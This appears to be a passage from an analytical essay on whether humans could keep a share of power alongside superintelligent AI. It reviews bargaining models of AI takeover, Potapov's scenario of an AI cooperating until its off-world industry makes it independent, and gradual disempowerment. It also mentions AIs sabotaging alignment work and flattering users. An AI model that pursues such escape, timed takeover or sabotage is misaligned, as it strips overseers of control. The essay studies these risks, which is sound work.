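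He compares humans to a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company has 400 hours, or ten ordinary working weeks, to act. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) describes how the staff, who mean well but can't wait weeks for every decision, would find ways to work around the executive. Clark, who works at the AI company Anthropic, finds this "quite persuasive".

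Aguirre concludes that superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it. Whoever built the first one would not control it for long, so winning the race would be self-defeating. He allows that a controllable superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers expanded its abilities gradually and could prove mathematically that it would behave as intended, but they would have to reverse most of their current priorities.

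Humans could share power with a superintelligence without supervising every decision, even if the speed argument makes close supervision look hopeless. They would need to keep some power that does not depend on quick reactions, such as the power of a slow executive who owns the building and can refuse to renew the lease. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) predicts that they would not keep any. It argues that a human who shared control with a superintelligence would eventually have nothing useful to contribute and would lose any role in decisions, whether openly or not. Humans could lose influence this way simply by being slow, even if no one broke the agreement.

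### Ways the bargain might hold

Goldstein starts from the fact that people, companies and countries have conflicting goals all the time, and most of these conflicts never become violent. An AI that could conquer humans more easily could presumably also avoid them or trade with them more easily, so its greater ability does not by itself show that it would choose conquest. Goldstein also notes that a rising power may have less reason to demand new terms if it benefits from trade under the old ones.

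This is a good reason not to assume that misaligned AI would mean war, but human history includes few cases in which one side's abilities grew as quickly as AI's might. Goldstein thinks the habits and institutions that keep peace among people developed when power shifted relatively slowly, and might not survive much faster change.

Potapov argues that an AI could also escape human control by expanding into space. It would cooperate while it still needed factories, equipment and scientific knowledge from Earth, and gradually build an industry that could run without them. Potapov uses the example of Mars, which has many of the necessary raw materials, and thinks such a project might take several decades to a century. Fighting early would be a mistake, because the AI would lose Earth's industry when it needed it most. Later, it would need Earth less and have less to fear from a shutdown.

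In Saklakov's model, this plan would increase the losses from an early takeover and slowly reduce the risk of shutdown, and both changes make fighting less attractive. Potapov argues this in words and does not add the AI's growing independence to the equations. His argument also seems much stronger from the AI's side than from the human side. An AI that built its own industry in space would become steadily harder to stop, and that kind of shift gives a declining power a reason to attack. Humans on Earth might see the first factories on Mars as their last chance to stop it.

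Potapov accepts that humans may be unable to promise continued cooperation, and that the AI may be unable to prove it won't exploit an opportunity to take over. He hopes that the prospect of a peaceful exit would make both sides less suspicious. That might make conflict less likely, but an AI that no longer needed Earth would have less reason to listen to anyone there, and it might still want Earth's resources. Potapov leaves the terms of coexistence at that stage to alignment.

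Humans and AIs could also try to make credible commitments before the balance shifts too far. In the two-period example, humans attack because peace is worth 0.2 less to them than war. A guarantee of more than 0.2 of tomorrow's unit, however strong the AI became, would remove their reason to fight. But it is hard to find a guarantee that a much stronger AI could not cancel.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other whatever the other does, even though the conflict would be very destructive. They propose giving AIs some of the basic private-law rights that companies already have, so that humans and AIs could make many small deals over a long period. They argue that the gains from this trade would far exceed the gains from war. Because each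 deal would be small, neither side would have to trust the other with very much at once. But the gains would have to remain large as the AI improved, and Mohseni's bargaining model suggests that they would shrink if the AI became less dependent on humans.

In his paper on war, Goldstein suggests giving AIs a role in democratic institutions, and perhaps their own territory, so that the two sides have more stopping points in common. He also proposes a cap on how fast AI capabilities can grow. In the example, a cap would prevent war if it kept the humans' chance of winning tomorrow above 0.3. The cap limits the shift in power that makes an AI's promises unreliable, so no one has to trust those promises, but every developer has to obey the cap. If governments later lifted it all at once, they could cause the sudden jump in capability that makes an early attack worthwhile.

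## Could humans lose their share without anyone taking it?

A cap on AI progress might stop an AI from growing strong enough to break an agreement, but humans could still lose power if everyone kept their word. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose influence through many separate decisions to rely on AI, without anyone seizing power. For example, a company replaces its analysts with AI, a ministry automates its casework, and a lonely person comes to prefer an AI companion. This could happen even if each AI did exactly what its user asked.

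### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a product. They also influence institutions just by being needed. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than deliberate steering and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People can buy coffee because someone pays for their work, and farmers and shippers supply it because buyers have money. If AI did the work more cheaply, consumers would no longer have wages to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so human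 skills could decline before AI matched them.

The early stages might look harmless. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simple model in which wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that humans will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs working alone. If so, people would still hold most jobs for a while.

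States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has a reason to provide schools and grant political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs guards, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. AI police and soldiers could remove that check, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began.

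Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for a tax on the tokens (small units of text) that AI models process, and urges governments to pass it while they still have a reason to. The paper exaggerates when it claims that most citizens of rentier states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens, who lack political influence more than they lack income. Norway is a more hopeful case, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its workers, so it doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that could do without them.

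Culture has depended on people too. An idea that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited how much damage any ideology can do. AIs could keep spreading such an idea even if it had no human followers left. They might also favour ideas that are easy for AIs to understand and pass on.

Kulveit and colleagues see an early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later make other companies' models behave similarly. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because AI systems reproduce it easily.

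In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, even though entertainment might still be almost free.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between these systems can spread the damage, although the same connections might also let the state regulate companies and public opinion restrain the state. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI could do the same, then use the favourable laws they won to make still more money.

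Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If AI takes people's jobs, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for their income just when it no longer needed their taxes. The state could also protect people from manipulative AI content, but only by gaining more control over what they see and say. Giving voters more power over the state would help only if AI had not already shaped what voters want.

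The paper calls the result "effectively irreversible" because people would have lost the things they use to correct mistakes, such as votes that matter, money and the ability to withhold work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar path and gives a more practical reason. It compares AI to a power grid that nobody can switch off without immense harm, in a society that has forgotten how to manage without it.

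But people who lose influence might later regain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way of ever restoring their influence. Kulveit and colleagues show why recovery would get harder, but not that it would become impossible. Their case is strongest if all three systems fail together, since a working democracy could rebuild an economy that served people.

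### A slope, unless something pushes back

According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions have reliably served human interests only because they needed human participation. That would make today's arrangement stable only until AI capability passes some point. Beyond that point, no balance of shared power would remain, and the human share would keep falling, as it does in the one-variable equation when the last factor is −1.

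Resistance might not stop the slide. If people resist with strength 2h, their resistance weakens as their share h falls, and the last factor becomes 2h − 1, which gives a knife-edge at one half. If they resist with strength 2(1−h), their resistance grows as their share falls, and the last factor becomes 1 − 2h, which gives a stable equilibrium at one half. So shared power could last if people resisted harder as they lost power and still had the means to do so. If they lost those means along with their power, resistance would protect them only if they had started with enough power.

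Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe feedback that makes the problem worse but almost entirely leave out resistance, which could slow it down. New technology has often provoked organised revolt. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička thinks the skilled workers AI now threatens may be better placed to organise than those earlier workers were. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths, which would make a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

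This is a fair criticism of any forecast that assumes the public will be passive. But Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. A strike also works only if the employer needs the strikers. Writers could halt production in 2023 because studios could not make scripts without them, and they would have had much less leverage if AI could have written the scripts. Resistance may therefore need to succeed early. Jedlička also expects people whose jobs depend on the AI industry to form a bloc that defends it.

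People keep their votes when they lose their jobs, which makes elections one of the more durable checks. But politicians might rely on AI to tell them what to propose, how to draft it and what existing law means. Courts could protect people's rights only if people could understand the law and the state still enforced it. Voters could use their own AI advisers to keep up, if those advisers served voters' interests.

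Consumers can reward products and media that are good for them, but only if they have money. The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that they will have plenty, that people who avoid harmful AI content will visibly do better, and that others will copy them. A co-author of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper replied under the essay that culture also shapes what people want. For example, someone with almost no money can influence the very rich by posting on social media.

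Another commenter doubts that AI-friendly culture would win even if it had far more funding. If a small budget is enough to make content about as engaging as it can get, pro-human groups could compete with 1% of the resources. This seems plausible for entertainment, where attention is limited, but less plausible for a recommendation system that decides which content people see at all.

### Could people keep their share by owning things?

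The most important objection is that people don't need jobs to have economic power, because they can own capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition from cheap copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%, and owners could hire superhuman AIs to manage their investments. The essay concludes that a few people would probably end up very powerful, but humans as a whole would not lose control.

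Beren Millidge (2025) replies to this kind of argument in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. English landowners held most of the country's wealth before the industrial revolution. Industrialists started with much less but soon overtook them by investing in factories, which earned higher returns than land and were far easier to expand. Millidge expects superintelligence to create new kinds of capital too. Owners would have to keep moving into the right assets as the whole economy changed, so owning part of today's companies might not be enough.

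Humans could keep getting richer and still eventually lose most of their share of wealth, if the wealth AIs control grows slightly faster. Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth, and the 1% that AIs control grows five percentage points a year faster than the rest. The human share would fall to a half in about 92 years, and to a tenth in only another 44. With a gap of 20 points, these times would be about 23 and 11 years.

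But the landowners lost to other people. Humans as a whole can lose only if some wealth escapes human control, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds no reason why competition would require that. An owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits.

The paper's side replies that people can own something in name and have little say over it. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes on behalf of a monarchy that once had real control over the money and now has almost none. Another commenter objects that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and later overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they had seen what could happen if they resisted. On this reading, the monarchy's history looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss.

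Property also depends on a state to enforce it. The paper's author argues that people living on investments would rely on the state more heavily, and the essay's author answers that property already depends on it completely. This is true, but today's state also needs the taxes and work of the people whose property it protects. If it stopped needing them, owners would need another reason to trust it.

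To make the state's task easier, the essay suggests that the government give everyone a sum of money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the income. People would then have an income that politicians did not have to renew every year. A later government could still cancel the scheme, but taking away property that people already own may be harder than cutting a benefit. What people are allowed to buy also matters. A defender of the paper noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in several leading AI companies, and blamed consumer protection rules rather than any fault in AI.

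### Would aligned AI warn people?

Aligned AI systems could warn their users that humans were losing power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies would have every reason to stop competing once truthful, superintelligent advisers told them that they would lose all their power if they continued. Because these people would deal with one another repeatedly, each could punish the others for cheating.

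A warning may not be enough, however. Suppose every company would be better off if all of them kept humans in charge of major decisions, but any company that did so alone would go bankrupt. Each could receive honest advice and still hand over control. Much then depends on whether better advisers make agreements easier to reach and enforce.

The essay gives a reason why they might not. Before one country's AI could trust another's, it would need to inspect the other's code and training data. The second country would refuse, because the inspecting AI might pass on its secrets. The essay also describes a scenario in which companies sell AI that flatters its users, because customers dislike bad news. Even so, its author guesses that humans losing all control even with aligned AI is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in a few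 people.

This dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. In the paper, it means that an AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts reasonably well. A government's AI might then serve the government as an institution, leaving politicians to approve its decisions. If it served the president personally, the country would be on its way to dictatorship. The essay asks why officials in the first case would not notice the problem and change the AI's goals.

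The essay also questions whether AI could stay partly aligned long enough for people to lose influence gradually. Millions of AIs might be working on alignment during that time. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation could make the next better aligned. If they were not, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. Partial alignment would then be a knife-edge, because AIs would move toward either better alignment or takeover. But the essay acknowledges that AIs could be harmless and still have no interest in solving alignment, in which case partial alignment might persist.

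### Votes without power

People may miss even a truthful warning if other news holds their attention. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) argues that AI systems which select news for its emotional pull would keep governments busy with visible crises. Agencies that deal with slow problems would lose money and staff, and people who can predict a financial collapse would leave if they spent all their time on emergencies. As human judgment got worse, handing more decisions to AI would look more sensible. AI systems would keep applying the values people had given them years earlier, and nobody would have the skill to challenge them.

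People would still vote, and representatives would still approve budgets, but AI systems would already have settled the real choices. Sahoo calls this a "self-stabilizing equilibrium". Humans would keep formal authority, but the arrangement would be close to full AI dominance and hard to leave.

In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions reach the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Giving people ways to contest AI decisions and reserving some attention for important but less visible problems delays this to 25 to 35 years but doesn't prevent it. These estimates depend on how strong Sahoo assumes each mechanism to be, so they are poor evidence about when or whether this will happen. Sahoo's more useful point is that a right to challenge decisions doesn't protect people if those who know how to use it are gone.

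His remedies are deliberately inefficient. Only a supermajority could change the budgets of agencies that work on long-term problems, some major decisions would require human deliberation, and barriers between the economy and politics would make it harder for companies to buy influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more burdensome such protections are, the more reason people have to get around them. They expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps. If only some countries adopted such limits, the countries with the strongest economies might be those whose citizens had the least power.

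## When do mathematical models give a stable middle?

Sahoo's simulation ends with AI in charge, but other models of people and AI end differently, and a few settle in the middle. The outcome depends mostly on whether a small gain makes the next one easier, which produces a tipping point, or harder, which produces a stable middle.

Most of these models are about skill or the spread of AI tools, and none describes a superintelligence bargaining with humans. They still matter for shared power because people who can do a job without AI can refuse to use it, and they lose that leverage if they forget how to do the job.

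### Skills that fade without practice

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, link human capability, H, to delegation, D, which is the share of tasks that people hand to AI. Both run from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the equation for H, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do and forget at rate β because of the tasks they delegate. Learning builds on existing skill, so it is very slow when H is near zero. The small number ε (0.01) makes it possible for people who have completely lost a skill to start learning again. In the equation for D, K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when other people delegate. The strengths of these two motives are γ and δ.

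People who delegate lose skill, which widens the AI's lead over them, so they delegate still more. When K is below 1, the system has two stable states, full skill with no delegation (H = 1, D = 0) and no skill with full delegation (H = 0, D = 1). Between them is a saddle, the two-variable counterpart of a knife-edge. The system reaches the saddle only if it starts exactly on the boundary that separates the two outcomes, and from anywhere else it moves to one stable state or the other.

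As AI improves, the saddle moves closer to the skilled end. In a simplified case with no peer pressure, ε = 0, and equal rates of learning and forgetting, it lies at H = K and D = (1−K)/(2−K). People exactly as skilled as an AI with K = 0.5 could delegate up to a third of their tasks without sliding into dependence. The limit falls to 13% at K = 0.85 and 9% at K = 0.9.

Park and colleagues also simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with some randomness and an AI that failed 5% of the time. Average human capability stayed above 0.8 when K was below 0.8, but was 0.594 when K was 0.85 and 0.162 when K was 0.90.

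The equations alone keep the skilled end stable for any K below 1. The cliff appears in the simulation because chance pushes people across the boundary, which gets closer as the AI improves. The cliff's location therefore depends partly on how much randomness the simulation includes. Park and colleagues found it between 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied their other assumptions, and they call the threshold a hypothesis.

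Forced practice weakens the loop. With K at 0.9, people ended up with a capability of 0.127 if the AI never failed, but 0.346 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised capability from 0.159 to 0.305, and requiring two fifths raised it to 0.528.

### What people do when they lose skill

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show more precisely where the tipping comes from. They write θ for a person's skill, p for the fraction of tasks the person delegates, and θ_a for the AI's skill:

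dθ/dt = θ(1−θ)[(1−p)(1−θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1−p)[(1−θ)² − (1−θ_a)²]

Here Δ is the strength of forgetting and κ is the speed at which people adjust their habits. The squared terms measure how far human work and AI work each fall short of perfect, so people delegate more when the AI's work is better than theirs.

Suppose Δ is 2 and a rule fixes delegation at one third of all tasks. Skill then settles at 0.5, which is a stable middle. Someone below that level improves, because practice teaches a beginner more, and someone above it gets worse, because there is more to forget.

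If people choose how much to delegate, and the AI's skill is also 0.5, then human skill of 0.5 with one third of tasks delegated is still an equilibrium, but it becomes a saddle. A person who falls slightly below the AI's level delegates more, practises less and falls further behind. Lost practice causes tipping only because people respond to it by delegating more.

A law that reserved some tasks for humans could make the middle stable if people obeyed it. But as AI improved, each person would gain more by breaking the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect this problem with burdensome protections.

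Early results can also mislead people about which way they are heading. Suppose that, with the same settings, someone with a skill of 0.4 delegates 30% of tasks. Their average squared error immediately falls from 0.36 to about 0.33. But they are in the low-skill basin, so they will end up delegating everything, with an error of 0.25. Without AI, they would eventually make no errors, at least in this optimistic model of learning. If the AI were nearly perfect, quality would not suffer in this way, but people would still lose the ability to work without it.

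### Either result from one equation

AI may also become less attractive to use as it spreads. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) consider crowding in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*. AI systems tend to produce similar work, so an AI-assisted essay or design stands out less when many people use AI.

In their model, a fraction x of people use AI. A person working unaided earns b_h times their skill. Skill ranges from η for someone who never practises to 1 for someone who always does. A person working with AI earns b_a − cx, where c is the strength of crowding (not the threshold c in the one-variable example). People tend to copy those who earn more.

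Average skill settles at 1 − (1−η)x. If everyone who works unaided has this average skill, AI's advantage over unaided work is

b_a − cx − b_h[1 − (1−η)x] = b_a − b_h + [b_h(1−η) − c]x.

Writing Γ (gamma) for the last bracket gives

dx/dt = x(1−x)(b_a − b_h + Γx), with Γ = b_h(1−η) − c.

The sign of Γ determines whether the middle is stable. As AI spreads, skills fade and unaided work gets worse, by an amount measured by b_h(1−η). This makes AI more attractive, while crowding makes it less so.

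Suppose b_h is 1 and η is 0.5. With weak crowding (c = 0.2), Γ is 0.3. If b_a is 0.8, AI's advantage is −0.2 + 0.3x, which is zero when 67% of people use AI (x = 0.67). This middle is a tipping point. If 70% use AI, the advantage is +0.01 and AI spreads to everyone, but if 60% use it, the advantage is −0.02 and people abandon it.

With strong crowding (c = 0.8), Γ is −0.3. If b_a is 1.1, the advantage is 0.1 − 0.3x, which is zero when x is 0.33. The advantage is negative if 40% of people use AI and positive if 30% do, so use returns to 33% from either side and the middle is stable. If h is the fraction who work unaided, these two cases become the two one-variable equations from the start, with thresholds of 0.33 and 0.67.

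Real populations might tip less easily than this equation predicts, because people who work unaided practise more and so are more skilled than average. Frigerio and colleagues account for this by dividing b_h(1−η) by 1 + ρ, where ρ (rho) is how fast skills change relative to habits. In the example with weak crowding, Γ becomes negative once ρ passes 1.5, and tipping is then impossible however much people gain from using AI. But when people change habits slowly, the population can split into skilled people who avoid AI and unskilled people who depend on it. Humans as a group would keep some leverage, though the skilled minority would hold most of it.

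Random changes of habit also weaken tipping. If m is the rate at which people switch for reasons unrelated to payoff, two stable states can exist only when Γ is greater than 8m. With Γ at 0.3, there can't be two stable states once m reaches 0.0375.

A stable middle that relies on crowding is fragile, because crowding depends on AI producing repetitive work. Frigerio and colleagues show that more varied AI output reduces c and makes widespread AI use harder to reverse. In the example with strong crowding, if c fell to 0.2 and nothing else changed, everyone would end up using AI.

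### Rivals that limit themselves

Kavadar, Demirci and Isik (2026), in *Near-critical interior dynamics in a model of state—society interaction*, borrow a standard model of competition between two species and apply it to the power of a state, L, and of its society, S. If both adjust at the same speed, the equations are

dL/dt = L(1 − L − a₁₂S)

dS/dt = S(1 − S − a₂₁L).

The state and society each grow more slowly as they get bigger, and each also slows the other's growth. The coefficient a₁₂ measures how strongly society holds back the state, and a₂₁ how strongly the state holds back society. When both are below 1, each side limits itself more than its rival limits it, and the middle is stable. When both are above 1, the middle is a tipping point, a case that Kavadar and colleagues set aside. When only one is above 1, one side takes over.

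If a₁₂ is 0.5 and a₂₁ is 0.7, the state settles at 0.77 and society at 0.46. Raising a₂₁ to 0.9 lowers society to 0.18, and raising it to 1 lowers society to 0. If AI took the place of the state, humans could lose their power this way, as they do in the one-variable example when the stable middle falls to zero.

Kavadar and colleagues are mainly interested in how slowly a stable middle can recover. If both coefficients are 0.5, a small imbalance shrinks by half in about 2 units of time. If both are 0.95, it takes about 27. Their algebra supports this slowdown, but their simulations do little to demonstrate it. They describe one pair of coefficients, 0.48 and 0.55, as close to the threshold, but the product of that pair is 0.26, and the system reaches the threshold only when the product is 1.

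### Competition between near-equals

Rivalry can also keep both sides strong. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) models a contest over national income between the elite who run a state and the rest of society. Each side builds up its capacity for the contest, measured from 0 to 1. The side with more capacity usually wins, but luck also matters. A little extra capacity is therefore worth most when the two sides are close, because it is then most likely to decide the contest. Capacity decays without investment, and a side that has fallen below a certain threshold needs more resources to rebuild.

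The model has three stable outcomes. In an inclusive state, both sides have full capacity. In a despotic state, society has none, and in a weak state, the elite have none.

Suppose, using numbers chosen here for illustration, that extra capacity is worth 1 minus the gap between the two sides, and maintaining capacity costs 0.4 per unit. A side with capacity below 0.3 has an extra cost equal to its shortfall. If the state starts at 0.7 and society at 0.5, more capacity is worth 0.8 to each, so both invest. The state stops growing when it reaches 1, and society catches up.

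If the state starts at 0.9 and society at 0.1, more capacity is worth only 0.2. Neither side invests enough to keep what it has, and society also faces the extra cost. Society falls to zero and the state to 0.6, so the state ends up weaker than it would have been with a strong rival.

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the three outcomes with Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro. They estimate that in 1860 Switzerland collected about 10% of national income in taxes and despotic Prussia only 5%. But they could not find figures for Swiss local taxes from that period, so they inferred the Swiss total partly from much later data.

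In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, only the inclusive outcome remains if both sides care enough about the future. A weak side may then be willing to invest heavily in rebuilding so that it can compete in later contests. In Saklakov's model, patience instead makes an AI more likely to seize control, because the AI can win permanently, whereas the loser in Acemoglu and Robinson's model can rebuild and compete again.

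The balance between near-equals also depends on a shared ceiling. When two sides have the same costs and are both above the threshold, they invest equally, so the gap closes only because the leader reaches the ceiling of 1 first. If an AI with no ceiling took the state's place and could maintain its capacity at a cost of 0.2, it would keep growing until it led by about 0.8. Extra capacity would then be worth 0.2 to humans but cost them 0.4, so they would let theirs run down to zero.

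AI could also upset the balance between a state and its citizens without holding any power itself. According to *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*, a summary of a paper that applies Acemoglu and Robinson's ideas to AI, AGI is likely to push societies toward either a despotic state or a powerless one.

### A stable middle with edges

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* models humans and AI directly. It represents the resources, trust and social legitimacy of humans and AIs, along with the AIs' development, as a list of numbers, x:

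dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³.

Here b is outside support, ν (nu) limits runaway growth, and A is the total damping of change minus the mutual benefits that amplify it. The paper proves that if the damping is stronger than the amplification, the system has exactly one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting point. Governance adds damping, so it makes this condition easier to meet.

The proof does not guarantee that humans do well at the equilibrium. It also assumes that society as a whole always moves toward higher values of a single measure, which combines safety, mutual benefit, reversibility, AI development and low conflict. That assumption leaves out an AI that pursues its own gain at humans' expense, the case that worries pessimists most.

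The paper's simulations use a simpler model that tracks human well-being, AI development, governance and conflict. Out of 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination, and 7.0% to "low-benefit lock-in", a state in which coexistence brings little benefit. The condition in the proof cannot hold in this simulation, because under that condition every starting point would lead to the same equilibrium.

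These percentages depend on which starting points the simulation includes, so they are not probabilities, and the paper describes its simulations as illustrative. The pattern of outcomes is more informative. The simulations usually ended in coexistence when AI development started low and in domination when it started high. Removing governance also led to domination. Very strong governance prevented domination but held back AI development so much that coexistence scored almost as badly as it did with no governance.

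Both this simulation and Acemoglu and Robinson's model have a stable middle, but a large enough shock can push the system out of it. The one-variable example behaves the same way if its last factor is changed to (h−0.2)(h−0.5)(h−0.8). A human share between 0.2 and 0.8 then returns to 0.5, but a share below 0.2 falls to 0 and one above 0.8 rises to 1. Someone who saw the system recover from several small shocks could not tell from those recoveries how close the edge was.

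### What carries over to superintelligence

A superintelligence would be far outside the range these models were built for, but their equations show what happens as AI approaches or passes human ability.

| Model | Result with weaker AI | What happens as AI improves |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Two stable ends with a saddle between them | At K = 1 the skilled end loses its stability, and only dependence remains |
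| Huang and Vishnoi | Two stable ends with a saddle between them | The low-skill basin grows until it includes any given starting point short of full skill or zero delegation |
| Frigerio and colleagues, weak crowding | A tipping point at 67% AI use when b_a is 0.8 | Everyone uses AI once b_a passes 1 |
| Frigerio and colleagues, strong crowding | A stable middle at 33% AI use when b_a is 1.1 | The middle moves to 67% when b_a is 1.2 and disappears at 1.3 |
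| *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* | A stable middle alongside AI domination | Starting with more developed AI usually leads to domination |

In the models of delegation, whether there is a tipping point or a stable middle matters mainly before superintelligence. After that, people delegate everything unless something makes unaided human work more valuable or limits how much they may delegate. In Frigerio and colleagues' model, for example, the stable middle, where power is shared, lasts only until AI capability passes some point.

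However, delegating everything to AI does not always mean losing power. The AI in these models is a tool with no goals of its own, and a person who relies on an obedient AI may still own it and decide what it does. People lose power by losing a skill only when they need that skill to check the AI, replace it or bargain with it.

The evidence for tipping is also thin. Park and colleagues chose their forgetting rates to match experiments on deskilling. They also fitted their equation for H to mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international test of school students, and it explained about 95% of the variation. But they took each country's internet use as given and did not use the equation for D, in which people respond to lost skill by delegating more. Tipping depends on that equation, so the good fit is not evidence for tipping. They acknowledge that the data support their forgetting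 rates, but not the existence of two stable states or a threshold.

Their estimates of where today's AI falls on the scale raise another doubt. Using four benchmarks, they put GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023, just above their threshold of about 0.85, and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 two years later. If these figures are right, the collapse should already be under way in any field where people can freely delegate. But benchmark scores may overstate how useful an AI is at work, and the model does not predict how long a whole society would take to lose its skills.

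## Would need and trade preserve a human share?

People who had forgotten how to work without AI could still keep some power if the AI wanted something from them. Noah Smith places his hopes in well-paid work, Robin Hanson in law, and Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein in trade. None of these hopes depends on the AI caring about humans.

### Jobs that AI leaves to humans

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people gain by specialising in the work for which they give up the least other work. He borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because typing would take time away from making deals.

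Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, republished in 2026, applies this reasoning to AI with an example. Suppose an AI doctor provides $1,000 of value in an appointment and a human doctor provides $200. The computing power the AI needs could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering instead. Using it for medicine would waste $1,000, so the human gets the job even though the AI is five times better at it.

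The example works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting humans. Smith suggests computing power, which AI needs and humans do not. He doesn't think cheaper computing would weaken the argument, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI, making it more wasteful to use AI for anything else.

Critics reply that comparative advantage determines who does which job, but not whether the job pays enough to live on. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one. According to *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss*, humans could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages. In the medical example, suppose the computing power for one appointment cost only $100. If a human doctor took five hours to do as much good as one AI appointment, she could charge no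 more than $20 an hour.

Smith expects rising demand to stop the price from falling that far. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that the principle depends on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is strong enough. Smith himself discusses a model by Korinek and Suh in which wages collapse suddenly, though not completely, when machines take over the last task that only humans could do, because human work then stops making the machines more productive and becomes a poor substitute for them. If this is right, high wages would do little to assure us that humans would stay valuable.

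Smith worries more that humans and AI will compete for energy and land. Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed because people found more profitable uses for the land and labour that horses required. Smith thinks chips may stay scarce because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. But he also wants laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land, and he expects most governments to act before people starve.

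This solution assumes that humans still control the government. Smith also assumes that humans own the AIs and receive the profits, and he worries that AIs might one day demand to own their means of production. His argument gives humans a reason to expect good wages while they hold power, but it doesn't explain how they would keep it.

### Law without shared values

Hanson's hope doesn't require humans to be useful forever. *Prefer Law To Values* considers a period when robots are not yet vastly more capable than humans. He argues that humans should then want robots to be productive and to accept a common law for settling disputes. What robots want matters little, in his view, if they get it mainly through voluntary exchange.

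Later, when robots are far more capable, humans would be like people choosing a country to retire in. They would have few skills to offer, so they would care mainly about whether the residents respected their property. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* reproduces Hanson's argument that humans could have a long and prosperous future if robots used the same law with humans as among themselves. Humans' property would pay for a comfortable life, but it would not give them a central role.

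History gives this some support. *Seek Peace, Not Values* points out that people have learned to live peacefully with strangers through trade, contracts, law and treaties, without first agreeing on what matters in life. But the strangers in these examples usually had something to offer or could fight back. Hanson also recognises that the rich might outbid everyone else even if peace held. If AIs bid up the price of land, landowners would get richer, but tenants might have nowhere to live.

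Hanson's proposal also needs something to enforce the law once humans no longer can. Mohseni argues that the enforcer would then be either another AI, whose attitude to humans would matter, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. Humans might still be safe, but even with the law they would need an AI that protected them.

### Why contracts might prevent a war

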